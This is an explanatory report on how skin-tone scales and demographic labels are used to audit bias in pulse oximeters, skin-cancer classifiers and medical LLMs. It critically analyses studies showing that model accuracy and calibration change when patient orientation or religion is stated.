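Dermatologists have long used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts people into six types by how their skin responds to ultraviolet light. People of type I always burn, and people of type VI, who have deeply pigmented skin, never do. Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the scale in the 1970s to help doctors choose a safe first dose of ultraviolet treatment, and the original version had no types for dark-skinned people. The scale does not measure colour, since a person's type stays the same for life even though their skin may darken every summer. AI researchers nevertheless often assign a type from a photograph, without knowing how the person's skin reacts to sun.

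The sociologist Ellis Monk developed the Monk scale, a chart of ten shades from very light to very dark. An observer picks the shade nearest to the patient's skin. The scale has more shades for dark skin than the Fitzpatrick scale does, but the result still depends on the observer's judgment.

The individual typology angle, or ITA, comes from an instrument. A handheld spectrophotometer shines light on the skin and measures what the skin reflects. It reports L*, the lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b*, which is positive for yellowish colours and negative for bluish ones. The formula is

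ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A reading of L* = 65 and b* = 15 gives arctan(15/15), which is 45 degrees. A reading of L* = 40 and b* = 15 gives arctan(−10/15), or about −34 degrees. Higher angles mean lighter skin. In a standard set of bands, 55 degrees and above is very light, 41 to 55 is light, 28 to 41 is intermediate, 10 to 28 is tan, −30 to 10 is brown, and below −30 is dark, so the first reading is light and the second is dark.

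ITA has weaknesses too. It combines lightness and yellowness in one number, so two people with equally dark skin can get different angles. If b* in the second example were 8 instead of 15, the angle would be −51 degrees. The bands also differ in width, with "light" covering 14 degrees and "brown" covering 40. An audit that uses only the bands therefore averages over a wider range of colour among brown patients than among light ones, much as a broad category averages over detailed groups.

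| Measure | What it records | Steps | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | Response to ultraviolet light | 6 | The patient's history, or a rater looking at a photograph |
| Monk | Apparent colour | 10 | An observer with a chart |
| ITA | Lightness and yellowness | Continuous | A spectrophotometer, or software reading an image |

### Oximeter studies that measured colour

EXAKT is the largest of the studies here to measure skin colour directly. The National Health Service (NHS) in England prompted it after sending oximeters to people with covid-19 at home. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five of those fingertip models on 903 intensive care patients in 24 English units. They deliberately over-represented patients with dark skin, measured individual typology angle (ITA) on the back of the hand, and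 paired each oximeter reading with a blood sample taken immediately afterwards, which gave 11,018 pairs.

For patients with dark skin (a median angle of −44 degrees), readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher than for patients with light skin (46 degrees), depending on the model. This matters because NHS guidance told people at home to seek medical help at 94% or below. Among patients whose true blood oxygen was 92% or below, the oximeters gave readings above 94% more often for dark skin, at 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate for light skin across the five models. On the worst model, this happened 62.2% of the time for dark skin and 26.9% for light skin. False alarms were less common for dark skin.

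A small shift can have this effect because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose that for patients whose true level is 91%, an oximeter's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, centred on 91.5% in light skin and 93% in dark skin. About 11% of the light-skinned patients and 31% of the dark-skinned ones would get a reading above 94%. Similarly, the chest X-ray models ranked patients about equally well across groups but had different error rates at a shared threshold.

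EquiOx, which the FDA ran with the University of California, San Francisco, covered 631 intensive care patients at one hospital and 1,760 pairs of measurements. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarises the results that Carolyn Hendrickson presented in March 2025. The median reading was 1.7 points below the blood test and was too low in every skin colour group. After adjustment, with skin colour measured by ITA, readings were 0.5 points higher in dark skin than in light skin, so on average they were closer to the blood test. A reading that is too low leads to an unnecessary check, whereas one that is too high can hide an emergency. One reading in five was too high, and this was more likely in patients with dark skin and in Black patients.

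The two studies emphasise different outcomes, so they seem to disagree about how much the difference matters. The average error across all intensive care patients mostly reflects people with plenty of oxygen, for whom a one-point error in either direction changes little. In EXAKT, the median blood oxygen was 96% and only 16% of samples were at 92% or below. The oximeters tended to read too high at low levels and too low at high levels, so the errors that can do harm are hard to see in the overall average.

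Race and measured skin colour thus gave results in the same direction in EquiOx, but they grouped patients differently. About 21% of the patients were Black and only 14% had dark skin by ITA, so at least a third of the Black patients were not in the dark group. About 33% had light skin and 25% were White, so some of the light group were Asian, Hispanic or of another race. In EXAKT, 232 patients were recorded as White, but only 111 patients of any ethnicity had light or very light skin, so more than half of the White patients must have had hands that measured intermediate or darker.

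If pigment causes the error, a test by race understates the gap, as in the earlier insurance example. If two-thirds of Black patients and no White patients have dark skin, a 20-point gap between dark- and light-skinned patients appears as a gap of about 13 points between Black and White patients. The test also does not reveal the error in dark-skinned South Asian patients, whom it may average with light-skinned East Asian patients or leave out.

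The size of the problem varies by device, so a hospital can't infer from the general literature whether its own oximeter model has the bias. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled nine studies of a single oximeter, with more than 10,000 data points. The only significant difference in average error between dark and light skin was 0.28 percentage points, at true oxygen saturations of 70% to 80%. Hao, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Skin Tone on Pulse Oximetry in Critically Ill Patients*, found differences in intensive care, especially in darker skin, and called for research into how much skin tone contributes compared with other factors.

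### The FDA's 2025 draft guidance

FDA guidance from 2013 recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers seeking clearance for a pulse oximeter test it on at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that is more. According to Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters skin tone bias*, researchers at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A manufacturer may have tested dark-skinned volunteers without mentioning it, but a buyer could not tell this from the summary.

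In January 2025 the FDA proposed a much stricter test. Its *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 pairs of measurements, with true oxygen levels from 70% to 100%.

- An observer rates the colour of each volunteer's forehead on the Monk scale. At least a quarter of the volunteers should fall in each of three groups, shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10.
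- An instrument measures ITA on the forehead. At least half of the darkest group should be at −50 degrees or below, which is darker than most of EXAKT's dark-skinned patients, although EXAKT measured the hand.
- An instrument also measures ITA where the sensor touches the skin, since a fingertip and a forehead can differ.
- The manufacturer records race and ethnicity as well. A footnote warns that the Monk scale is not a proxy for racial and ethnic diversity.

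To pass, a device must have a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, below 3 percentage points. Its average error must also differ by less than 1.5 points between any two Monk groups when true oxygen saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is 70% to 85%. The same limits apply to the difference in average error across a 100-degree change in ITA at the sensor.

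These limits may be too loose. Every oximeter model in EXAKT missed at least 2.3 times as many low-oxygen cases in dark skin as in light skin, including the one whose average readings differed by only 0.6 points, well within the 1.5-point limit. The comparison is rough, because the FDA's volunteers would be healthy and EXAKT's patients were critically ill, but a limit on average error does not limit the gap in missed cases. A limit on the difference in sensitivity at a common threshold, such as 92%, would limit that gap directly.

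As of early December 2026, the FDA has not finalised its draft guidance on pulse oximeters, and the 2013 guidance still applies. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the draft only under "Under Construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising it is now among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, which runs to the end of September 2027. This is a higher priority than before, but it does not commit the FDA to finalising the draft.

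### Skin-cancer classifiers on lighter and darker skin

A skin-disease classifier takes a photograph and estimates, for example, whether a mole or growth is cancerous. Skin colour directly affects the photograph, and many collections of skin photographs either contain few images of dark skin or don't record skin colour at all.

Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues ran the best-known test on darker skin in 2022. They tested three existing classifiers on 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, divided about evenly among Fitzpatrick types 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The classifiers' AUROCs were 0.72, 0.64 and 0.61 on types 1–2, and 0.57, 0.55 and 0.50 (no better than guessing) on types 5–6. Each group had only about 50 to 75 malignant images, so each figure could be off by roughly 0.1 in either direction. But all three classifiers did worse on types 5–6, and retraining on part of the new collection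 closed the gap.

Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (September 2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, studied how the grouping of skin types affects a classifier. They combined Daneshjou's collection with a larger one, Fitzpatrick 17k, and kept 2,110 clearly benign or malignant images. They trained one type of image-recognition network on different sets of 165 images, tested each version on 50 images from each skin group, and repeated this 20 times. The table shows the average AUROC.

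| Training images | Tested on types 1–2 | Tested on types 3–4 | Tested on types 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from all three groups | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Only the group being tested | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Types 1 to 4 merged | 0.84 | 0.86 | not tested |

Training a separate model for each group reduced the gap between the best and worst groups from 0.10 to 0.06. Merging Fitzpatrick types 1–2 with types 3–4 lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the share of cancers caught and the share of benign lesions cleared, from 0.79 to 0.75 on types 1–2 and from 0.83 to 0.79 on types 3–4. Shah and colleagues report that only the losses on types 1–2 were statistically significant. They conclude that coarse skin groups can harm performance and recommend replacing the Fitzpatrick scale with one such as Monk or ITA.

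The experiment supports only a narrow warning about coarse groups. Each model was trained on 165 images, so the merged model had about half as many images of types 1–2 as the model trained on those types alone, which may explain part of the loss. In practice, a developer who merged two groups would usually gain images overall. The team also merged the lighter types, whereas critics of the Fitzpatrick scale complain that its darker types are too broad. The team could not test a finer division of types 5 and 6 because Daneshjou's collection records them together.

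Shah's results for dark skin are also the reverse of Daneshjou's, with the best scores on types 5–6. One likely reason is the difference in training, since Daneshjou's team tested classifiers built by others. Another is that Shah's test images came from the same two collections as the training images, which may make them easier to classify. The dark-skinned group had 216 images, and each run used 165 for training and 50 for testing. The twenty runs reshuffled the same images, so they are little evidence of how the model would perform on dark-skinned patients elsewhere. The team kept only two kinds of cancer from the larger collection, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, so a good score there is no evidence that the model detects melanoma.

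### Disagreement between raters and between automatic methods

Few image collections come with instrument readings, so auditors usually have people or software estimate skin colour from the pictures. For *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) collected 7,299 images of people, some of them AI-generated, and had six annotators from different ethnic backgrounds label skin colour. A label counted as valid if at least four of the six agreed. With the ten-step Monk scale and an older 36-step scale, fewer than 30% of the images got a valid label. Lu switched to six categories with plain names, such as "tan" and "brown", and added written descriptions and example pictures.

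The FDA, by contrast, describes the Monk scale as highly reliable between raters. Both findings can be true, because two observers who regularly differ by one shade will rarely agree exactly but will put people in nearly the same order. Lu's pictures also varied in lighting on purpose, while the FDA's observers would judge people in person. Most one-shade disagreements don't change which of the agency's three wide groups a person falls into, except near a boundary, such as when one observer rates a volunteer 7 and another 8.

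Software does not remove the problem. Lu tested a conventional method that finds the skin in a picture, calculates ITA from its pixels and converts the angle to one of the six categories. It was right 24.8% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Five multimodal AI models, which take both pictures and text, scored between 40% and 49% and tended to label intermediate skin as lighter than it was. A model that Lu trained on the new images reached 74%. Most of those failures come from lighting, because a face in shadow has darker pixels and the formula cannot separate the shadow from the skin.

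In *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025) measured the effect of lighting using 10,000 computer-generated close-ups of skin with known melanin content, under 18 lighting conditions. Three methods of calculating ITA from the pixels gave estimates that correlated with true melanin content at 0.62 to 0.71. Melanin alone explained 39% to 50% of the variation in the estimates, and lighting explained a further 21 to 31 percentage points. When the team converted ITA to Fitzpatrick types, balanced accuracy was only 27% to 29%, although most errors were off by one type. A neural network reached 72%, but it was trained on images from the same generator and might do worse on real photographs.

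Martin and colleagues measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer held against the skin, with a typical standard error of 3 degrees for each patient. Software can calculate an angle of the same name from a photograph, but it is much less reliable. Random errors in the angle make the measured gap between skin-tone groups smaller than the true one. If software puts a quarter of each of two equally large groups in the wrong one, true sensitivities of 90% and 60% will appear as 82.5% and 67.5%. Bad lighting may also cause errors in both the software's estimate of skin colour and the classifier under test. An audit that finds no gap using estimated skin tones is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than one that finds no gap using instrument readings.

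### What race records that a colour scale cannot

Skin colour is closer than race to the mechanism of a device that works by light. But ITA cannot replace race in an audit, because some of what goes wrong for Black patients has nothing to do with how their skin reflects light.

In EquiOx, readings were also more likely to be too high in patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, poor circulation or a low body temperature. In 2022 an FDA advisory panel agreed that factors other than pigment, including weak blood flow, explain part of the difference. Several of these conditions are more common among Black Americans, as is sickle cell disease, which the FDA's sample label lists among the factors that can affect accuracy. Two patients whose skin colour measures −40 degrees, one with diabetes and one without, may get different errors from the same oximeter. A test by race would capture some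 of the difference in illness, possibly more than a test by colour alone.

Race is also associated with what happens after the reading. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* reviews studies of whether patients with undetected low oxygen waited longer for treatment or died more often, by race. How staff perceive a patient may affect how quickly a nurse orders a blood test or whether a doctor believes the patient's report of breathlessness. Measuring skin colour with a spectrophotometer would not have revealed the bias that the 2019 audit found in care-management software. Similarly, a skin-cancer classifier could perform equally well at every ITA while dark-skinned patients still reached a dermatologist too late.

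Race is also practical to use because hospitals already record it. Sjoding's team could examine about 48,000 pairs of measurements with little extra work, while EquiOx, which had roughly 88 dark-skinned patients, needed staff at the bedside for two years to collect 1,760 pairs. Comparisons by race gave regulators much of the reason to act. Race worked well as a first screen but was less useful for finding the cause of the differences and deciding what to change.

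Separating the effect of skin colour from that of race requires data on both for the same patients. Researchers can then compare errors between Black patients and everyone else with similar ITA. If the errors match, a better sensor or a new calibration should remove the gap. If they don't, illness, circulation or care is involved, and a new device will not be enough. The American College of Cardiology's summary of EquiOx lists Black race and dark skin as separate risk factors but gives no estimate for one with the other held constant. EXAKT's data could support this comparison because it has ITA for all 903 patients and a recorded ethnic group for 737, although only 177 of those were Black.

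## Sexual orientation and religion in medical exam questions

Race is a rough proxy for skin colour, but it has almost no overlap with sexual orientation, and no instrument can measure orientation or religion. Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested both in *Calibrated?* by adding them to the patient descriptions in US medical licensing questions.

The researchers took their questions from MedQA, the exam benchmark that Alaa and colleagues found to be a poor guide to performance on real cases. From the questions about adults, they excluded any that concerned psychiatry or already mentioned orientation or religion, then sampled 2,364 of the rest. They inserted a sentence such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Muslim" just before the final sentence of each question. The orientation was heterosexual or homosexual, the religion was Catholic, Muslim or atheist, and some versions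 stated both. The rest of each question stayed the same, as in any counterfactual vignette.

Nine models answered every version, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two of them, OpenBioLLM-70B and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, had extra training on medical text. Each model had to reply with only the letter of its chosen option. GPT-5.1 ran in its standard mode, without its optional step-by-step reasoning.

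### Confidence from ten answers

A wrong answer is less dangerous if the model signals that it is unsure, because a hospital can then pass the case to a doctor. Testoni and Calixto therefore measured confidence as well as accuracy, using semantic entropy. They asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choices and the options in a new order each time, and measured how far the ten answers agreed. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would count as the same answer. In a multiple-choice test, the four options are already the groups.

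If *p* is the share of the ten answers that went to an option, the entropy is the sum of −*p* × ln(*p*) over the options. It is zero when all ten answers agree and would reach ln(4), about 1.39, if they were spread evenly over four options. Confidence is 1 minus the entropy divided by 1.39. Suppose a model picks A seven times, B twice and C once. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80, and the confidence is 1 − 0.80/1.39 = 0.42.

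The Brier score then takes the difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It squares this difference for each question and averages the squares over all questions, so lower scores are better. In the example, a right answer adds 0.58² = 0.34 and a wrong one adds 0.42² = 0.18. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores 1 on that question, the worst possible result.

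The confidence figure is not a probability. A model that chooses the same option seven times in ten gets 0.42, even if such answers are right 70% of the time. The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, because it gets worse when a model makes more mistakes at the same confidence. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge this and also report the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band.

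### Results for the two orientation labels

The table shows six of the nine models. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and changes in the Brier score are relative to the baseline. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two labels.

| Model | Accuracy, no label | "Heterosexual" | "Homosexual" | Brier score, no label | "Heterosexual" | "Homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
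| GPT-5.1 | 89.21% | −0.80 | −1.35 | 0.07 | −1.6% | +6.0%* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.31% | −1.74 | −2.92 | 0.08 | +13.6% | +29.3%* |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.43% | −1.40 | −3.05* | 0.12 | +9.0% | +10.8% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.44% | −2.65 | −7.21* | 0.10 | +13.5% | +32.0%* |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.39% | −0.25 | −0.97 | 0.17 | +1.6% | +6.0%* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.58% | +0.72 | −0.33 | 0.24 | +1.0% | +3.7% |

OpenBioLLM-70B lost about 170 right answers out of 2,364 with "homosexual" in the question and about 63 with "heterosexual". GPT-5.1 lost about 32 and 19, so the choice of orientation made a net difference of 13 questions.

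The percentage increases in Brier score are small in absolute terms because the baselines are low. Llama-3.1-70B's 29% rise takes it from 0.08 to about 0.10, and GPT-5.1's 6% rise is less than 0.005. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error barely changed with the label "homosexual" (from 5.53 to 5.54 points), whereas OpenBioLLM-70B's rose from 5.03 to 6.90. The evidence that the label damaged GPT-5.1's calibration on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak.

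GPT-4.1-mini's result is more worrying for a hospital that relies on the model's confidence. Its accuracy fell by 3 points with the word "homosexual", but its average confidence fell by only 0.13 points. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would catch few of the extra mistakes.

### How much of the drop comes from orientation

Almost any extra sentence makes an LLM do worse on these questions. Across nine models and five single labels, accuracy fell in 40 of 45 results. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) inserted irrelevant remarks into MedQA questions, such as a joke about a novel or a comment about an aunt's friend, and accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9% depending on the model. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. The remarks were designed to mislead, each using a medical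 term from one of the wrong options, so they probably lowered accuracy more than a neutral sentence would.

Testoni and Calixto had no neutral sentence for comparison, such as one about the patient's hair colour. The closest is "heterosexual", which they describe as having a negligible effect on accuracy, though their results don't quite support that. Across the nine models, accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 points with "heterosexual" and 2.7 with "homosexual". For GPT-5.1, a drop of 1.35 points with "homosexual" counted as significant, and six models had larger drops than that with "heterosexual".

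The fairer test compares the two orientation labels with each other. Accuracy differed significantly between them in two of the nine models, the Brier score in six and confidence in three. The test for accuracy, McNemar's test, uses only the questions that a model got right with one label and wrong with the other, and checks whether these changes favor one label. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend this check on direction instead of a flip rate. GPT-5.1's net loss of 13 questions would have been significant only if no more than about 44 questions had changed in total, counting both directions.

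All nine models were less accurate with "homosexual" than with "heterosexual", though most of the individual gaps are too small to establish on their own. Their agreement is weaker evidence than nine separate studies would be, because the models answered the same questions and five of them are versions of Llama. Still, 11 of the 27 comparisons between the two labels were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two.

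The gap also remained when the wording changed. For four models, Testoni and Calixto moved the label to the opening of the question, as in "A 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual comes to the physician". "Heterosexual" then lowered scores by less than half a point in three of the four models, while "homosexual" lowered them by between 1.4 and 3.5 points in all four. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" in six open models gave similar results to the original wording. On a separate set of 423 questions on psychiatry and substance use, models did about equally badly with either label, though a gap of one or two points could easily go undetected in a set that size.

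The models respond to the patient's orientation, with a median gap of about one point of accuracy. OpenBioLLM-70B is an outlier with a gap of 4.6 points, which shrank to 1.5 when the label moved to the opening.

### Religion and combined labels

Religion had less effect. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with "Catholic", 1.3 with "Muslim" and 0.6 with "atheist". The drop with "Muslim" was hardly larger than the drop with "heterosexual". The experiment did not rule out distraction as the cause of all these losses.

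Testoni and Calixto make the stronger claim that orientation and religion together often lower scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. Their clearest example is Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which lost 2.37 points with "homosexual", 1.10 with "Catholic" and 5.58 with both. But the combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses in only eight of the 27 combinations (nine models and three religions). In 12 of the 27, the combined loss was smaller than the loss with "homosexual" alone. OpenBioLLM-70B, for example, lost 7.21 points with "homosexual" and 2.65 when the patient was also Muslim. On average, the combinations lowered scores by 2.8 points, about the same as "homosexual" by itself.

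These results don't show that harms generally add up or multiply when labels are combined. Combined labels can still matter in a particular model, and the only way to find out is to test them.

The labels are also broad. "Homosexual" covers gay men and lesbian women, whose risks of HIV and other infections differ greatly, and the published figures average the two groups together. "Muslim" covers people who fast during Ramadan and people who don't. No label covers bisexual or asexual patients, or Protestants, Jews, Hindus or Buddhists. Testoni and Calixto say they chose these labels as examples, to keep the experiment manageable. A developer who ran the same test could claim only that the model treats these five descriptions alike.

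### Open-ended answers and an HIV diagnosis

Doctors and patients don't normally give a chatbot four options to choose from, so Testoni and Calixto had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rewrite the questions without options. They gave the rewritten questions to three of the models, using only the orientation labels. GPT-5-mini then grouped the ten answers by meaning and marked them against the official answer.

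| Model | Accuracy, no label | "Heterosexual" | "Homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69.25% | −0.64 | −3.81* |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.47% | +0.17 | −1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.12% | −1.51 | −3.56* |

For GPT-5.1, the gap between the two labels grew from 0.55 points with answer options to 3.17 points without them. This is the best evidence that the multiple-choice format did not create the effect. The calibration results are less clear, because GPT-5.1's Brier score got 5.3% worse when the label was "homosexual", while Llama-3.1-8B's improved by 3.3%.

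An intensive care doctor independently marked 82 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 89% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. A marker that errs on 11% of answers can still measure a gap of 3 points, because random errors affect both labels and tend to shrink the difference between them. The result would be doubtful only if GPT-5-mini marked answers about gay patients more harshly. Testoni and Calixto accept that this is possible, and 82 answers are too few to rule it out. The official answer was the only standard for marking, so a reasonable alternative diagnosis would usually have counted as wrong.

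In one of these questions, the patient had kidney failure caused by cirrhosis of the liver (hepatorenal syndrome), and GPT-5.1 gave that diagnosis when the description did not mention orientation. When "homosexual" was added, it diagnosed HIV-associated nephropathy, a kidney disease caused by the virus, although nothing else in the description suggested HIV. Its confidence stayed high, so a rule that sends low-confidence answers to a doctor would not have flagged the case.

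The models' answers may be defensible. HIV is more common among gay men than among other men in the United States, and a doctor might well want to rule it out. Exam questions also rarely contain irrelevant details, so a model trained on many of them may have learned to treat every sentence as a clue. In one question in the study by Vishwanath and colleagues, a boy with a urinary infection joked that a novel's plot was as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called the remark a crucial hint and chose the single-stranded DNA virus, while noting that this virus doesn't typically cause such infections. Real medical notes contain many details that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the effect there could be smaller or larger.

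That explains the error, but a slightly higher chance of HIV does not outweigh a description that fits liver disease. Testoni and Calixto chose this single example as an illustration. They did not count how many of GPT-5.1's extra mistakes involved HIV or any other stereotype, so nobody can say whether stereotypes or plain distraction caused most of them.

### Why tests of race and gender could not find this

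Other researchers have used the same exam questions to test the effects of race and sex. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) took 150 MedQA questions and added an opening that described the patient as a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Across six models, the answer differed from the answer to the original question in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Some of these changes are random variation, and some come from the fixed opening, which in one case described a 45-year-old White man when the question was about a 25-year-old woman.

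Even a flawless version of this test would not measure the effect of sexual orientation, because none of its six descriptions mentions it. OpenBioLLM-70B could answer identically for all six and still score 7 points lower when a patient is gay. The null result that Young and Matthews found for race and sex in pain treatment has the same limit.

An audit of patient records by race would also miss the problem, because gay patients are a small minority in every racial group. More data will not help unless the records include sexual orientation.

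### Other evidence on gay and religious patients

Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, tested ChatGPT 5.3 in March 2026 on 50 real questions that people had sent to a counselling website. Each question had three versions: the original, one that began by saying the writer was straight, and one that began with a statement such as "I am a lesbian". The practical advice was much the same in all three, but ChatGPT mentioned the writer's identity in 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and in 2 of the 50 straight ones. In nine of the LGBTQIA+ versions, the reviewers judged that it dwelt on identity without good reason. For example, it told a gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh that many gay men use humour as a social shield.

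Some of those 39 mentions may have been welcome, since a good counsellor might also acknowledge what a client has just disclosed. The method also inflates the counts by including any behaviour that appeared in at least one of three runs. The 50 LGBTQIA+ versions mix gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer and transgender writers, which leaves too few of each to compare.

In one unchanged question, a woman who had not mentioned her orientation asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop and whether her medication could be the cause. ChatGPT replied that being bisexual is not something that needs to stop. Callihoo and colleagues opened a new chat for each question but used the app's default settings, under which ChatGPT may carry over details from earlier chats, so the mention of bisexuality may have come from another of their test questions.

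Religion has had less attention. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) cites the best-known early finding, from 2021, that GPT-3 completed 66% of prompts about Muslims with violent content, against 5% to 15% for other religions, and notes that few papers have studied religion in depth since. Two recent health studies include religion, but their designs make the results hard to use.

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models in mid-2025 for six kinds of bias, including religious bias involving Buddhism, Islam and Judaism. In one task the models matched words to groups, and in another they chose between two patients. The models showed little religious bias in the matching task (0.18, where 0 is neutral) but more religious bias than any other kind when choosing between patients (0.40, meaning about 70% of choices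 followed the stereotype). When a patient asked for a religious accommodation, such as a special diet, DeepSeek-Chat often defaulted to the standard protocol and treated the request as a complication.

A hospital assistant could plausibly fail religious patients in that way, and a test of diagnoses would miss it. But the models had to pick one patient or the other, so they could not answer that both should get the same care. The study's main claim, that stronger associations predict discriminatory choices, also conflicts with its own odds ratios, which are below 1 and so indicate the opposite.

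Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025), in *Robust or Suggestible?*, asked two models whether a cancer patient would suffer a particular drug side effect. All 1,000 cases came from reports of side effects that had happened, and the prompt stated that the answer without any personal details was "Yes". It then gave the patient's religion or another characteristic and asked the model to reconsider. "Accuracy" therefore measures how often the model kept the answer it had been given. When ChatGPT-4o played the role of a patient, it kept that answer for 78% of Jewish patients, 77% of Christians, 82% of atheists and 56% of patients described only as "religious". Christians are religious, so the 21-point gap between those two labels is better evidence of sensitivity to wording than of prejudice.

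The newest OpenAI models in these studies are GPT-5.1 and ChatGPT 5.3. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) also re-tested GPT-5 on emergency cases with 32 patient labels, some of them LGBTQIA+, and found that its decisions varied with the label at least as much as GPT-4o's. None of the studies covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models or the Claude and Gemini models in use in December 2026. Testoni and Calixto did not test any model in a reasoning mode.

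It is hard to guess how newer models would do. Vishwanath and colleagues found that distractions reduced accuracy less in more accurate models, and least in reasoning models such as o3. But GPT-5.1, by far the most accurate of the three models in the open-ended test, had the widest gap between gay and straight patients. DeepSeek's reasoning model showed less bias than its standard one in Jia and colleagues' matching task, but it sometimes used its reasoning to justify a biased choice.

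### Deleting identity from the prompt

Testoni and Calixto give three reasons why it is not enough to remove a sentence about orientation from a question when it makes the model's answer worse. Orientation and religion are often relevant to care, models can infer them from other details, and a model that is safe to use should not give a worse answer because of a harmless sentence.

The third reason is the weakest, because a hospital could delete the sentence and still demand a more robust model. The second is a practical obstacle, because a man's notes may mention his husband or a drug he takes to prevent HIV. Removing every such clue would mean removing his next of kin and part of his medication list.

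The first reason is the most important, but the exam experiment cannot test it because Testoni and Calixto left out every question that already mentioned orientation or religion. Those are the questions where the information might have mattered. In the remaining questions, deleting the label could hardly do any harm.

For *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) worked with clinicians who specialise in LGBTQIA+ health to write 38 prompts, including some where identity should change the care and some where it should not. A lesbian woman needs cervical screening on the same schedule as any other woman, and a gay man with a runny nose most likely has a cold. But a man who has sex with men should be offered particular tests for sexually transmitted infections. A bisexual man who has had sex without a condom may benefit from doxycycline,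 an antibiotic that can prevent some of these infections if he takes it soon afterwards. The trials that showed this covered gay and bisexual men and transgender women, so his orientation is part of the reason to prescribe it.

The four models, all from May 2024, made mistakes both by using sexual orientation where it was irrelevant and by ignoring it where it mattered. For the man with a runny nose, Claude 3 Haiku cited his history of male partners as a reason to consider covid-19. None of the four suggested doxycycline for the bisexual man, although the prompt stated his orientation. Deleting sexual history and orientation from the prompts would have prevented the covid-19 remark, but it would also have removed the reason to suggest doxycycline.

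Reviewers judged 43% to 62% of replies inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 47% to 65% when it did not. Those totals would support a claim that the models are fair. But with about 20 prompts in each set, one reply changes a model's figure by around 5 points, so the totals could not show a modest gap. The individual replies are more useful because they show which advice was wrong and why.

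Religion can also affect treatment in cases other than surgery on a Jehovah's Witness. A patient who fasts from dawn to sunset during Ramadan may need to take diabetes drugs at different times. In interviews for *Cultural and religious influences on Arab American healthcare experiences*, one participant described being happy when staff already knew Ramadan had started.

Deleting these details makes sense for a tool with one narrow job. Software that reads X-rays for fractures has no use for a patient's religion. An assistant that answers any question about a patient sometimes needs such details, and somebody with medical knowledge has to decide when. A bias test for that assistant therefore needs cases where the details should change the answer and cases where they shouldn't, with the correct answer to each written down in advance. A test that only counted how often the answer changed would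 pass a model that never suggested doxycycline to anyone.

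## Income, housing and gender identity in emergency department cases

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, varied patient characteristics including income, housing, work, race, gender identity and sexual orientation, while keeping the medical facts the same. An auditor can therefore use the AI answers to work out what a test limited to race and gender would have found.

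### The patient labels and the four questions

According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), nine LLMs produced more than 1.7 million recommendations for 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real and half were synthetic.

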